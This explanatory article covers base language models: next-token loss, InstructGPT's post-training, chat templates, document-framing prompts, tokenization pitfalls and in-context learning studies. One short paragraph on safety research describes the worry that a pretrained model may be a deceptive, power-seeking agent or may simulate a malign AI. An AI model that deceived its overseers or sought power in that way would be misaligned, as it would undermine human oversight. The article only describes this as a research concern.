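# Prompting base language models, and the decline of access to them

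## What a base language model is

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for everything that could come next. A *base* language model is one that its developers have trained only to make this prediction, not to follow instructions or act as an assistant. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT began as base models and went through further training before release.

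OpenAI opened an interface to its GPT-3 base models in June 2020, and it scheduled the last two base models it offered to the public for shutdown on 28 September 2026. On the product page for one of those two, *davinci-002*, OpenAI describes its base models as able to handle language and code but "not trained with instruction following", and advises most customers to use something else. People still developed a good deal of skill in using base models, and most of it follows from how the models predict text.

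### Tokens, loss and the softmax

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. There are tens of thousands of possible tokens. In the stage called pretraining, developers collect a huge body of text, including scraped web pages, books and code, and run the model over it. The model predicts the next token at each position.

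The training procedure scores the predictions with a single number, the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to bring that number down. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the token that did come next:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to token t based on the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, while a probability of one half adds 0.69 and one in a thousand adds 6.9.

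Under this formula, pretraining pushes a model towards the actual distribution of what people write, including rare and incorrect text, rather than towards the best answer. This explains much of what base models do. Suppose that after some passage one continuation appears 70% of the time and another appears 30% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39.

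The probabilities start out as raw scores. For each token on its list the network computes a score, called a logit, which can be any number at all. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that are all positive and sum to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. With only three tokens, scored 5, 3 and 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and the probabilities come out at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Only the gaps between scores matter. Adding 10 to all three changes nothing, while adding 1 to one of them multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7. Customers could reach in at this point: OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its older interface, documents a setting that adds a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token. A bias of 1 nudges the token's chances, and −100 amounts to a ban.

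To produce text, software draws one token from the next-token distribution, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. Because the model conditions on the tokens already drawn, one odd choice early on can change the rest of the passage. Generation stops at a length limit, at a string the user has named, or when the model produces the special token that separated documents in its training data. With no prompt, OpenAI's completion models start from that separator and write as if beginning a new document.

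### Turning a predictor into an assistant

Predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks, as OpenAI's researchers pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They addressed this with a form of post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

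Customers of plain GPT-3 sent few prompts that looked like instructions. The team needed such prompts, so the contractors had to write the first batch.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and still did so 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a few-shot prompt, which contains solved examples of the task. The preference also held on prompts that customers had sent to plain GPT-3, according to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). That check matters because many of the test prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have favoured the tuned model. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language benchmarks, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary next-token training back in.

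All this took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. OpenAI interpreted this to mean that post-training mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Later work is consistent with this. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, models tuned on one narrow task did far better than their base versions on a test of general instruction-following. Apparently, very little training, even on a narrow task, can change how a base model responds to a request.

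A chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, which *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, calls the "critical insight" for understanding such models. A conversation therefore has to become one long string before the model reads it, and a fixed set of markers called a chat template does this. Meta's documentation for its Llama 3.1 models gives the template for a user who asks "What is the capital of France?" The string opens with a start marker and a header for the system role, followed by the model's knowledge cutoff, the day's date, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and a marker that closes the turn. The user's header, the question and another closing marker follow. The string ends with a header for the assistant, and the model writes its reply after that header. For the pretrained version of the same model, the entire format is the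 start marker followed by the user's text.

Hugging Face warns that chat templates vary even between two chat models tuned from the same base. Base and chat models also end text differently. For Llama 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists an end-of-text token that only the pretrained models generate and a separate token that the chat versions use to end a turn.

Companies that sell access to models offer two interfaces to match. A completions endpoint takes a free-form string and returns a continuation. Microsoft's *Learn how to generate or manipulate text using the legacy completions API* gives the example "As Descartes said, I think, therefore", which the model continues with "I am" with high probability. A chat endpoint takes a list of messages, each with a role, and the provider's software applies the template without showing it to the customer. OpenAI notes that a chat request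 with a single user message works much like a completion prompt, and that a customer can simulate a chat by formatting a completion prompt as a dialogue. But customers can't send the model a bare string through an ordinary chat endpoint, because the template is always added around it.

### One question, two kinds of model

A chat model given the question about France inside its template replies that the answer is Paris. Liden (2024), in *Basics of Instruction Tuning with OLMo 1B*, gave the same question to the base version of a small open model from the research institute AI2, and the model continued, "How many countries are in Europe? Is there a country called Russia?" It then produced more questions and some shaky geography. When Liden typed "The capital of France is" instead, the model continued with "the city of Paris".

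The base model had learned the fact, but the first prompt did not elicit it. On the web, a bare question often appears in a list of other questions, such as a quiz or homework sheet. One line gives little evidence about what sort of document it comes from, so a model that reproduces the distribution of its training text will assign a fair share of its probability to another quiz question. The chat template removes this ambiguity because, in the post-training data, an answer follows the user's question and the assistant header.

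This behavior isn't limited to models as small as OLMo 1B. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did the same. An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compares GPT-3's and InstructGPT's responses to the same prompts. One prompt defines "serendipity" and adds "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3 wrote three more definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same instruction, as if writing a worksheet. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three other story assignments. InstructGPT wrote the requested sentence and story.

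The researchers picked these prompts from a larger set, some of them to show off InstructGPT, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The same appendix includes cases where GPT-3 did the task. Given a news article followed by three numbered questions, it answered all three in a numbered list, though it got the first one wrong. Given a piece of code followed by the word "Description:", it described the code. Liden's summary, that the base model "does not answer direct questions", is fair for his five prompts but too strong as a general rule, because a base model answers when an answer is the most likely continuation of the text.

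### Two borderline models

Whether a model counts as base depends on its training history, which companies do not always publish. Two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 era are good test cases for this distinction.

The first, text-davinci-002, looked like a base model because customers sent it raw text through the completions endpoint. Most people who followed these models believed that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. In the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a researcher who had written at length about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" admitted that this was wrong. Commenters pointed to a model index that OpenAI had just released. According to the index, OpenAI had used supervised tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored seven out of seven. Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT researchers, added that few if any of those outputs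 came from base models. Because text-davinci-002 had learned from examples of good assistance, it does not meet the definition of a base model, whichever endpoint served it. OpenAI classified it the same way in July 2023, when it announced replacements for its older models. It offered new base models to users of davinci and its smaller counterparts, and sent users of text-davinci-002 to an "InstructGPT-style" model.

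The correction matters because the researcher had been writing about mode collapse, the tendency of a model to produce only a few kinds of output where a base model would produce a wide range. If text-davinci-002 did this without RLHF, then milder tuning can also narrow the distribution of outputs. This is not quite proven, since the highly rated outputs used to tune it may have come from models trained with RLHF, and text-davinci-002 may have learned the tendency from them.

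The other model, code-davinci-002, belonged to OpenAI's Codex family, which had extra training on public code. People usually treat it as a base model despite this extra training, because learning to predict code is still learning to predict documents. Instruction tuning would disqualify it, and second-hand accounts conflict on whether it had any. *GPT is something really wide*, an online explainer, cites OpenAI as saying that text-davinci-002 was a tuned version of code-davinci-002, which would make code-davinci-002 the untuned parent. *GPT Lineage*, a blog post, says that code-davinci-002 itself came from a combination of Codex and instruction tuning. The first account fits the order of the products better, since OpenAI would have had less reason to make a separate instruction-following model from a parent that already followed instructions. "Base model" is probably the right label, but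 outsiders cannot check it. It is similarly uncertain whether newer downloadable models are base models, because their pretraining may include instructions and solved problems.

### Why safety researchers care

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, which may pursue their goals in ways nobody wanted. A predictor-based strategy tries to avoid this problem by getting useful work from a model that only predicts text and has no goal of its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest version. It describes prompting a model as asking what the rest of the world's text would look like if the prompt were part of it. For example, one could show the model a researcher starting a project and have it predict what that researcher has written a year later. Hubinger and colleagues think this is the safest known way to get human-level or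 slightly better work out of language models, but they see serious dangers in it, chiefly that the model may predict text written by another, malign AI. They also concede that nobody knows what a pretrained model is doing inside. The possibilities they list include the plain predictor they hope for, a loose bundle of rules of thumb, and a deceptive agent seeking power. They expect the simplicity of the prediction objective to favour the predictor, but they are less sure that this description still fits a model after RLHF, so a model with no post-training is the natural place to try the idea.

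## Writing a prompt as the opening of a document

To get an answer from a base model, the user has to write text that the answer would naturally follow, usually the opening of a document. This method is called document framing. Users of GPT-3 worked it out in 2020, mostly by trial and error, and traded tips on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell collected many of these tips in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) and tried to explain why they worked.

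### From a request to a document

Someone who wants a short explanation of what causes the tides can just ask a chat model. To get one from a base model, they first have to think about where such an explanation already exists, such as in a textbook, an encyclopedia or a magazine column, and what comes immediately before it there.

The user then writes the part of that document that comes before the answer, including its title, author, date and layout. Each of these is associated with differences in the text that follows. A title sets the subject and level, an author's name suggests a style and opinions, and a date of 1850 should change the physics in the text as well as the writing style.

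Prompt writers then look for other ways the text could reasonably go on, and add details to rule those out. Reynolds and McDonell show this with the prompt "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3 often continues with another French sentence, because nothing in the prompt shows that the French passage is over. It helps to start a new line after the sentence, to change the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English", or to put quotation marks around the sentence, although a French passage can contain quotation marks of its own. The most reliable fix is to put the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the line below it, so that almost any sensible continuation is a translation.

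The prompt should stop exactly where the answer would begin, and it often helps to write the answer's first few words too. OpenAI's guide *How to work with large language models* shows two prompts that get the name of a quotation's author, "Ted Chiang". The prompt for a model trained to follow instructions asks it to extract the author's name. The prompt for a model that only completes text gives the quotation with its attribution, followed by "The author of this quote is".

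The last step is to choose a stop sequence, the string at which generation ends. Without one, a base model will tend to continue after it finishes a translation, because in a document with "French:" and "English:" labels the most likely next line is another French sentence. Setting "French:" as the stop sequence ends the output after one translation. Longer outputs also tend to get worse. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) measured how unpredictable tokens were on average in outputs of different lengths. Base models' longer outputs were often more predictable and redundant per token, and post-training mostly shifted this relationship in the opposite direction.

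### Why extra detail helps

Reynolds and McDonell warn against imagining one person on the other end of the prompt. The model's probabilities cover the ways that *anyone* might have continued the text, so a vague prompt gets continuations that seem to come from different people with different purposes. For an ideal predictor, this can be written as a sum over the kinds of document the prompt might belong to:

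p(y | x) = Σ_d p(d | x) · p(y | x, d)

Here x is the prompt, y is a continuation, and d is a kind of document. Changing the prompt changes p(d | x), the weight on each kind of document.

An example with invented figures shows how much one detail in a prompt can matter. Suppose the bare question "What causes the tides?" comes from a worksheet 60% of the time, a forum thread 30% of the time and a reference article 10% of the time. Adding a title line that is twenty times as common above reference articles as above the other two changes the weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 2.0, so the reference article's share rises from 10% to 69%. A real model only approximates this calculation, and nobody has shown that it represents documents as a weighted list. But the calculation explains why a line with no information about tides can improve an answer about tides.

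### One request as three documents

Here is the tides question written as the opening of a forum thread:

> Homework Help > Physics > "what causes the tides?? due tomorrow" (14 replies). Top reply:

An anonymous volunteer writes the next words for a teenager in a hurry. The volunteer could be a physicist or another student who half remembers the lesson. The reply will probably be short and informal, and it could easily be wrong, a joke, or a complaint about people who don't do their own homework. This frame is bad for getting a correct explanation but good for finding out what people commonly believe about tides.

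The same request can become a section of a textbook:

> Introductory Oceanography, Fourth Edition. Chapter 9: Tides. 9.1 Why the sea rises and falls. Tides occur because

Now the author is an expert whose work an editor has checked, and the readers are students who know some physics. The continuation will probably mention gravity and the Earth's rotation, perhaps with an equation. It may also refer to a figure that doesn't exist, since textbooks often refer to figures. The prompt ends mid-sentence because, if it ended at the section heading, the model might continue with a list of learning objectives.

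A children's magazine keeps the expert and changes the reader:

> Ask a Scientist, the letters page for readers aged 7 to 10. This month Priya, aged 8, wants to know what causes the tides. Dr Helen Marsh, who studies the oceans, writes back: Dear Priya,

This frame encourages short sentences and everyday comparisons without an instruction to use them. The letter also ends with a signature, so "Dr Helen Marsh" would work as a stop sequence. Without a stop sequence, the model might go on to write next month's letter.

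Instead of naming an expert author, a prompt can state that the text is good. *How to work with large language models* suggests introducing an answer as "correct, high-quality, and written by an expert". If a prompt works as the opening of a document, this helps to the extent that such claims come before good writing in the training data, but they sometimes come before advertising.

### The space at the end of the prompt

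A prompt can describe the right document and still fail because it ends with a space. People naturally type one after the last word or colon, but this is a mistake with most base models.

The reason is that in GPT-2 and its successors, most tokens for words include the space *before* the word, so " one" and "one" are different tokens. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect on GPT-2 with the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". GPT-2 gives the token " one" a probability of 0.98 and completes the proverb about the one-eyed man. When the prompt ends with a space, the tokenizer turns that space into a separate token. The proverb then has to continue with "one", which gets a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the model's top choices produce "ills of the world are seen" instead.

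The problem isn't limited to spaces. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give a general condition for avoiding it:

encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) = encode(prompt + continuation)

Splitting the prompt and the continuation into tokens separately must give the same tokens as splitting them together. Xu and colleagues deliberately break this condition by giving a small Llama model the text "natural language processin". The model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002 as the next token. In its training data, "processing" was always a single token, so the fragments "process" and "in" are evidence that the word is something else.

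In English, the easy rule is to end the prompt on a complete word or punctuation mark with no space after it. Tokenizers split English text just before each space, so no token runs from the end of one word into the next. Other text is harder because a word boundary can fall inside a token. Xu and colleagues found that this happens at 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia, depending on the tokenizer, and at 3% to 38% of those within German compound words. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for every tokenizer they tried except Gemma's. When they asked models to finish repeating a sentence from a partial copy that ended at one of these boundaries, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models did no better.

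Software can fix some of this. *Token healing*, a page in the documentation for Guidance, a library for controlling language models, calls a final space "almost always a bad idea" with GPT models. Its remedy is to remove the prompt's last token and let the model choose a replacement that begins with the removed text. This fixes the proverb example, but Vieira and colleagues show that backing up by one token isn't always enough. Given "Hello, worl", GPT-2 still writes "worlwide" even with this fix. Exact methods, which consider every way of splitting the prompt into tokens, brought accuracy on the repetition test back to 100%.

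Many users never learn why their results are poor. *Practical consequences of tokenization details* (2025) describes an experimenter who was surprised to find that open models played far worse chess when the list of moves in the prompt ended with a space. A careless evaluator could easily have concluded that the models couldn't play chess.

### The devices in Reynolds and McDonell's paper

Reynolds and McDonell describe several ways to specify a task for a model. In the simplest, direct specification, a word such as "translate" or a layout with labels such as "French:" and "English:" points to something the model can already do. Another is demonstration, where the prompt includes solved examples. This suits tasks with an unusual format, though the model may treat the examples as parts of one continuing text.

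They also describe what they call a memetic proxy, a well-known character or situation that stands for a skill. The user can have Gandhi or Ayn Rand answer a moral question instead of listing the qualities of a good answer. The name conveys an outlook that would take paragraphs to describe. A conversation between a teacher and a student works similarly, because readers already expect the teacher to be patient and to correct mistakes.

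The French example relies on constraining the output. A good prompt has to fit the continuation the user wants and fit badly with the ones they don't. The paper uses this to explain why many examples work better than one. A single example could be the start of almost anything, but after a long list of translations, anything except another translation would be odd.

For problems that need reasoning, the prompt should delay the answer. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must compute it in a single pass from input to output. If the model writes out intermediate steps first, it can condition on each step. Reynolds and McDonell suggest openings such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices", and warn that reasoning written after an answer only justifies that answer. They also describe a way to end the reasoning automatically. After every new token, software checks how probable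 the phrase "Thus, the correct answer is" would be as the next text, and inserts the phrase when that probability peaks.

Finally, some prompts, called metaprompts, get the model to write its own prompt. One is the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", added after any question. A longer one tells a story about a machine called the Expert Generator, which finds the person best qualified to answer a question and then simulates that person.

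The paper's examples show the limits of these last devices. In one, the prompt defined f(x) = x*x, asked for f(f(3)), and included the line about splitting the problem into steps. GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but then gave the final answer as 27 instead of 81. In another, the Expert Generator was used to ask how to make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, and GPT-3 named Elon Musk as the expert. The prompt called for the person most qualified to answer, but GPT-3 chose someone who would plausibly appear in such a story. Reynolds and McDonell don't report scores for any of the reasoning devices or metaprompts, and support them with only a handful of examples.

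### The translation experiment

They did measure performance on one task, translation from French to English. They used two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

They compared three prompt formats. The first copied the one in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The "simple colon" format was the pair of labels described above. The "master translator" format had no examples. It consisted of a statement that a French phrase is provided, the phrase itself, and the words "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". The table also includes the scores OpenAI published for models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which Reynolds and McDonell assumed were Babbage and Curie.

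| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published score | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published score | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published score | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
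| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The format of a prompt matters. With no examples, changing only the wording raised Curie's score from 18.7 to 33.3. The simple colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten by 5.4 points on Curie but trailed it by 1.6 points on Babbage, so the paper's main claim, that the colon prompt is better, holds only for Curie. The master translator prompt beat the ten-example rerun on both models.

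No prompt in the experiment matched the scores OpenAI published for 64 examples. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't rerun that condition because of API limits, so they used ten examples instead. Their reruns of OpenAI's other prompts also gave different scores from the published ones, and Babbage scored nearly ten points lower with one example. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that the API had changed or that OpenAI had used settings it didn't report. Comparing the rerun and custom prompts with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with OpenAI's published scores.

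The table doesn't show that when OpenAI's zero-example prompt failed, GPT-3 often hadn't attempted a translation. Instead, it wrote another French sentence, or a row of blanks or underscores for a student to fill in. A low average score can therefore come from a mix of competent translations and text from the wrong kind of document. The paper recommends that benchmarks report scores with and without such cases, but doesn't do this for its own experiment.

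### Bad guesses about the author

When a prompt looks like a worksheet, a model continues it with underscores or with lists of further questions, as GPT-3 and OLMo did, instead of answering. Writing "Answer key" above the question, or writing the first words of the answer, usually makes this less likely.

A model can also continue a prompt as a careless writer would. Early users of GPT-3 advised each other to remove typos from their prompts, because text full of mistakes tends to continue with more mistakes. A sloppy question about physics can therefore get a sloppy answer from a model that could have written a good one. Irrelevant details can cause problems too, because details in published writing are usually there for a reason, and a model tends to use them.

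A prompt can accidentally read as the opening of a comedy. Reynolds and McDonell imagine asking GPT-3 to be very thorough, explain things simply and point out the user's errors. They say the result may well be a funny dialogue in which one character insists that the other is always wrong, and grows more and more exasperated. A list of demands at the start of a conversation looks like the set-up for a sketch. The teacher and student frame conveys the same instructions without suggesting a joke. Early users who asked GPT-3 for a parody of a famous novel sometimes got short, rude reviews of novels instead, or fan fiction with a preface by its author. They could usually prevent this by writing the first two or three sentences of the parody themselves.

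The model's own output can cause the same trouble. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes a Victorian story in which GPT-3 has a character take out a cell phone. The model then continues as if a human author had put the phone there on purpose, and one explanation for that is that the characters live inside a piece of fiction. In some of these stories, the characters end up speculating about the machine writing them. Anyone who wanted a Victorian story can fix this by deleting the phone before generating more text.

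### What a failed prompt proves

If small changes in wording can do this much, a single failure is weak evidence about a model's abilities. Arram Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, says that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. He ran four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story five times each on GPT-3, and reported that quality could differ radically. His argument doesn't depend on this small sample of twenty openings. Other early users argued more generally that sampling can show that a model has some knowledge but can't show that it lacks it.

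I think this is right, but it can turn into an excuse. No finite number of failures can refute the claim that some untried prompt would work, so a defender of the model never has to concede. A claim that the model can't do something therefore needs evidence besides failed prompts. That evidence might come from the model's structure. Early users noticed that GPT-3 was bad at rhyming and blamed the tokenizer, which hides the spelling and sound of words. They predicted that no prompt would fix this, and a single prompt that did would have proved them wrong. Evidence can also come from the model's probabilities. If a model gives the right and wrong answers equal chances under many different framings, that is better evidence of ignorance than a few bad samples.

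Good results also need careful interpretation, because someone who tries fifty prompts on the same test questions and reports the best one has partly measured how many prompts they tried. Reynolds and McDonell say that simple formatting changes would easily improve many of GPT-3's worst zero-example results, but they publish numbers only for translation.

### Rewording instructions

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language*, tested rewording on a larger scale, with twelve language tasks in six categories. The original instructions had been written for human workers, and they were long, abstract and full of background. The researchers rewrote them in five ways:

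- replacing abstract descriptions with patterns to copy, so that a request for "commonsense" questions became a list of phrases such as "what may happen" and "why might"
- turning paragraphs into bulleted lists, and "don't" into "do"
- breaking a task into smaller tasks
- ending with a statement of the allowed outputs, such as "Answer either Number, Date or Span?"
- swapping generic instructions like "answer the following question" for a description of the actual operation

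Each rewrite took about 15 minutes per task. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer appears in the output in the same order. Rewording raised the average score from 44% to 58% with five solved examples in the prompt, and from 33% to 50% with none. The reworded prompts with five examples also beat the original instructions with as many as 32 examples, which scored 50%. A smaller model trained on 5,000 examples of each task did better, at 67%.

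These scores come from GPT3-instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, so they don't measure what rewording does for a base model. The researchers also found gains on other models, including versions of GPT-2, which had no such tuning. Some of the errors they list look much like a base model's. Asked for an *incorrect* answer to "What is the capital of US?", GPT3-instruct wrote "Washington, DC". In 12 of the 100 errors they sampled, the model similarly did the ordinary task instead of the unusual one, and 14 involved copying lines from the instructions. They addressed the first type by adding an explicit constraint on the output, much as Reynolds and McDonell advise for GPT-3.

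### Evidence from newer base models

Most of the advice about titles, authors and characters is based on GPT-3 alone. Reynolds and McDonell expected their methods to work on any model trained to predict the next token on a large amount of human writing. That is plausible, since their argument is about the training objective, but they didn't test it. The evidence on token boundaries is much broader, covering GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and several other families.

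Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use document framing with base models, though mostly as a routine step in studying something else. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes collections of machine-written English and Czech made to match existing collections of human text. The researchers gave base models, including davinci-002 and the largest Llama 3.1, only the first part of each human text to continue. Chat models also needed an instruction to continue the text, because otherwise they tended to analyse it, summarize it or answer questions about it.

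*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compares how pretrained and post-trained models write about climate, poverty and homelessness. The researchers asked the post-trained models to describe something to a particular audience in a sentence. They gave the pretrained models the opening "If I had to describe", then the same subject and audience, then "in a sentence, I would write the following:". They made 64 versions by varying the template's wording.

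This is sensible practice, but because the two kinds of model were given different prompts, some of the difference between their outputs may come from the wording rather than post-training. Giving both the same prompt wouldn't solve the problem, since a bare instruction puts the base model at a disadvantage and an unfinished sentence is an odd prompt for an assistant.

Controlled tests of framing itself on recent base models are hard to find. One would be easy to run on a downloadable model. It could put each of a set of questions with known answers in a forum thread, a textbook and a letters page, then compare the accuracy and the share of outputs that attempt an answer. Testing several sizes of the same model would also show whether larger base models need less framing. Among the GPT-3 models, Curie gained 14.6 points from the simple colon prompt and Babbage gained 7.6, but results from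 two models on one task can't settle that question.

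## What solved examples in a prompt do

Besides describing or introducing the text that the user wants, a prompt can show it by giving several solved cases of a task and then an unsolved one for the model to finish. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 largely as a demonstration of this method. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added a single solved example, and a few-shot prompt contained as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. The model's parameters never changed, so any benefit came from the prompt.

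Lapata's lecture slides, *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, reproduce the translation prompts. They all begin with "Translate English to French:" and end with "cheese =>". The one-shot version has the line "sea otter => loutre de mer" in between, and the few-shot version adds examples for "peppermint" and "plush giraffe".

GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Its score on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, rose from 81.5 out of 100 with no examples to 85.0 with several. It still did poorly on ANLI, a hard test of whether one statement follows from another, even with examples. Across 42 benchmarks, scores with several examples rose faster with model size than scores with none.

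Brown and colleagues called the effect in-context learning, but in a footnote they left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

### Teaching a task or locating it

On the teaching account, the examples work like training data. The model processes pairs of inputs and answers, infers the rule that connects them, and applies it to the last input. If this is right, the answers in the examples need to be correct, since wrong answers would lead the model to the wrong rule. More examples should keep helping, as they do in ordinary training. A capable model should also be able to learn a rule that appears nowhere in its training text.

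According to the locating account, which Reynolds and McDonell defend, the model learned to translate, sort reviews and answer quiz questions during pretraining, because the web contains text that does all of these things. Examples give it evidence about which task the prompt calls for. In terms of the sum over kinds of document in the previous section, they change p(d | x), the weight on each kind, but not p(y | x, d). A handful should therefore be enough, and wrong answers should do little harm as long as they look like answers to the right task. No number of examples should produce a skill that the model didn't get from pretraining.

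### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested the effect of wrong answers in a prompt's examples. They used 26 datasets in which the model picks a label or one of several listed choices, and six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, including the base version of GPT-3. Prompts usually contained 16 examples. In one condition, the researchers replaced every example's label with one drawn at random from the possible labels.

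Giving the examples random labels lowered accuracy by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models still did much better with these examples than with none.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the prompt. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as well as prompts with no examples, or worse. The models apparently relied much more on the kind of text, the set of allowed answers and the layout than on which answer went with which input.

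This fits the locating account, and Min and colleagues connect it to Reynolds and McDonell's claim. But Min and colleagues disagree with the further claim that examples are unnecessary, because they consider examples the least ambiguous way to specify a task.

Random labels are a milder test than they seem, though, because with two possible labels they are right half the time and their errors follow no pattern. The prompt therefore contains no competing rule to learn, and a model that did learn from examples might treat the labels as noise and rely on what it already knew. Some losses were also larger than the average. With random labels, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on one financial sentiment dataset. When all the labels were wrong, it lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

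### Flipped labels

A harder test gives the model a consistent rule that contradicts what it already knows. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", but still scored the test answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples should keep its usual accuracy, while one that follows them should fall far below 50%.

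With 16 examples per label, flipping the labels in the examples cut text-davinci-002's average accuracy across the datasets from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the flipped rule as reliably as the normal one, so it mostly followed the flipped rule. Text-davinci-002 isn't a base model, but PaLM, a Google model with no instruction tuning, fell as low as 31%. GPT-3's base models fell only to about 50%, so the examples disrupted their usual answers without getting them to give the opposite ones.

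Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint about the task. Large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, PaLM scored around chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and well above chance with 540 billion. The largest models could even do linear classification, in which a weighted sum of numbers determines the label. To do this, a model presumably has to get the rule from the examples.

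Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow flipped labels appears with scale. Their comparison across model families is loose, because they class the largest GPT-3 model as "small" for behaving like the small ones. The PaLM models are better evidence, since they had the same training data and differ only in size. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that small models can't follow flipped labels. That experiment swapped positive and negative, rotated the three labels of an inference task, and compared the results with what each model predicted from instructions alone.

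Instruction tuning had mixed effects. The smallest tuned PaLM beat its base version by 9.6 points when the examples were labeled "foo" and "bar". But when the labels were flipped, no tuned PaLM of any size scored below chance, as a model that followed the flipped labels would. Someone who wants a model to adopt a strange convention from the prompt may therefore do better with a large base model than with its tuned version.

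### The order of the examples

The order of the examples matters, though neither account explains why. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) took four labelled sentences from film reviews and tried all 24 possible orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the same as guessing.

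Good orders don't carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy on the smallest and largest GPT-3 they tested, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.05. Adding examples raised accuracy but didn't reliably shrink the spread between orders. Larger models had a smaller spread on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but on sorting subjective from objective sentences it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3.

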